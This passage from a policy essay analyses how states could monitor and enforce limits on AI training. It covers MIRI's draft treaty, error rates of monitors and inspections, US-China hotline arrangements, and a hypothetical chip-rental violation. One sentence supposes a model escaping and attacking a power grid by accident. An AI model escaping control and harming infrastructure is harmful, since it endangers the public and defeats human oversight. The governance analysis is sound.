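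The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 goes much further. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far less than the leading models of 2024 used, and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but the limits would also apply to armies. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, a member may take "protective actions", even against a country that never joined. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI facilities.

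The draft allows force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, force must come after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain the attack, and members promise not to treat a permitted attack as aggression or retaliate for it.

This answers Iklé's question more directly than Daley's proposal does, and it does not depend on the Security Council. But a single member may judge the evidence and act on it, so the main safeguard against a mistaken attack is that member's caution. A government that has already broken the treaty's main rule is also unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate while missiles are hitting its data centres, and a country outside the treaty has made no such promise.

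### The case against automatic penalties

The usual objection to automatic penalties is that monitors make mistakes. Suppose they watch 200 large training runs in a year, one of which is a violation, and that the monitors flag a violation 90 per cent of the time and a permitted run 2 per cent of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and about 4 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five is correct. If every alarm brought sanctions, most of the sanctions would fall on states that had kept the agreement.

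If each alarm leads to an inspection with the same error rates as the monitoring, and the two make mistakes independently, about nine in ten of the cases that fail both checks are real violations. This is a strong argument for making the inspection automatic and basing the penalty on what the inspectors find. The advantage shrinks if the same thing, such as an unusual but legal training method, can mislead both the monitors and the inspectors.

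Automatic penalties can also cause escalation. If the next penalty takes effect on a fixed date, neither government can pause it during a promising negotiation without appearing to give in. The accused government may retaliate before the date, or end inspections, as Iran did. Governments also lose the chance to offer silence in exchange for a quiet concession, which helped President Carter over the Kalahari test site. Small, reversible penalties reduce these dangers. Extra inspections are particularly suitable because they place little burden on an innocent state and give everyone better evidence, although they could expose other military secrets at the same site.

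A different objection is that no penalty between great powers is automatic. The United States could sign an agreement to suspend chip sales after a finding against China, and then decline to suspend them because of a trade deal. An agreement can only make that choice more awkward, because the government would have to openly refuse to do what it had promised. Snapback suggests that this awkwardness has some value, since Russia and China had to argue that no valid sanctions existed instead of simply vetoing them, but it was not enough to change what they did.

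### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of the arrangements between the United States and China in late 2026 includes a penalty. In early September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words for different practices. Neither government has publicly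 endorsed the proposals.

Later that month Trump and Xi agreed on the general idea of the hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert.

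An incident channel depends on each government reporting on itself, so it is better suited to accidents than to violations. Arden would have good reason to call Belmar if one of Arden's models escaped and attacked a power grid by mistake, but no reason to call about a model it was training to do so. Belmar could use the line to ask, but Arden would not have to answer. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls on a military hotline after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials will not speak until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

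On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, Bessent first described the scope as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". The broader version would cover a drone selecting which truck to hit, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start a campaign. Under either, a government could say that an officer who approved a list of targets in the morning had been "involved" in every strike that day.

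| Arrangement | What it provides on monitoring | What it provides on response |
|---|---|---|
| Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, September | Notice of incidents by hotline | Explanations, so that an accident does not look like an attack |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Notice of a government's own incidents, not yet defined | Nothing announced |
| Understanding on human involvement, November | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

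*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The United States continues to rely on denial, which needs no agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in other countries.

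### One violation under two agreements

Suppose Arden's army again rents chips in three countries and begins a 90-day run to train its power-grid model. Belmar notices on day 30. Under an agreement that provides only for reports, Belmar raises it through the incident channel, and Arden replies that it is looking into it. Belmar needs until day 50 to establish what the model is for, and its allies argue until day 80. The host countries have no legal order ready and take another 14 days to cut off the army's access, by which time the run has been over for four days.

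Under the other agreement, anyone training a model of this size must declare it, whatever its purpose. The host countries have already passed laws that let them suspend a customer. Belmar demands an inspection, and within a week the inspectors have either found an undeclared run or been turned away. Either counts as a breach. The members then have five days to vote to block the suspension. If they do not, the hosts have two days to carry it out.

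| Step | Reports only | Agreed consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Belmar notices the run | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Belmar or the inspectors confirm the breach | Day 50 | Day 37 |
| The members reach a decision | Day 80 | Day 42 |
| The hosts cut off the chips | Day 94 | Day 44 |
| Share of the training completed | All of it | About half |

The agreement saves fifty days without improving Belmar's sensors. The shorter decision accounts for half of that time. Confirmation is also quicker, because the inspectors only need to show that nobody declared the run, not prove what it was for.

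It should also deter Arden better. In the earlier inspection game, an undetected model was worth 10 to Arden and a detected one 8, and a penalty of 30 that followed detection only a quarter of the time could not deter Arden. If the penalty always follows detection and half a model is worth 3, Belmar needs to detect just over 27 per cent of violations, or 10/(10 + 30 − 3), to deter Arden.

If Belmar is wrong, and a host country merely lost the declaration, the inspectors find this out by day 37 and the run continues without interruption. The customer has had to put up with a week of inspections, and Belmar has lost some goodwill.

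The result is much worse if Arden's army trains the model on its own bases. Arden can turn the inspectors away, and no host country can switch off the chips. The breach is still official by day 37, but the members can then only attack or restrict trade, which might take years to hurt Arden. If the army instead spends a week adapting a downloaded model, it finishes before the inspectors could arrive.
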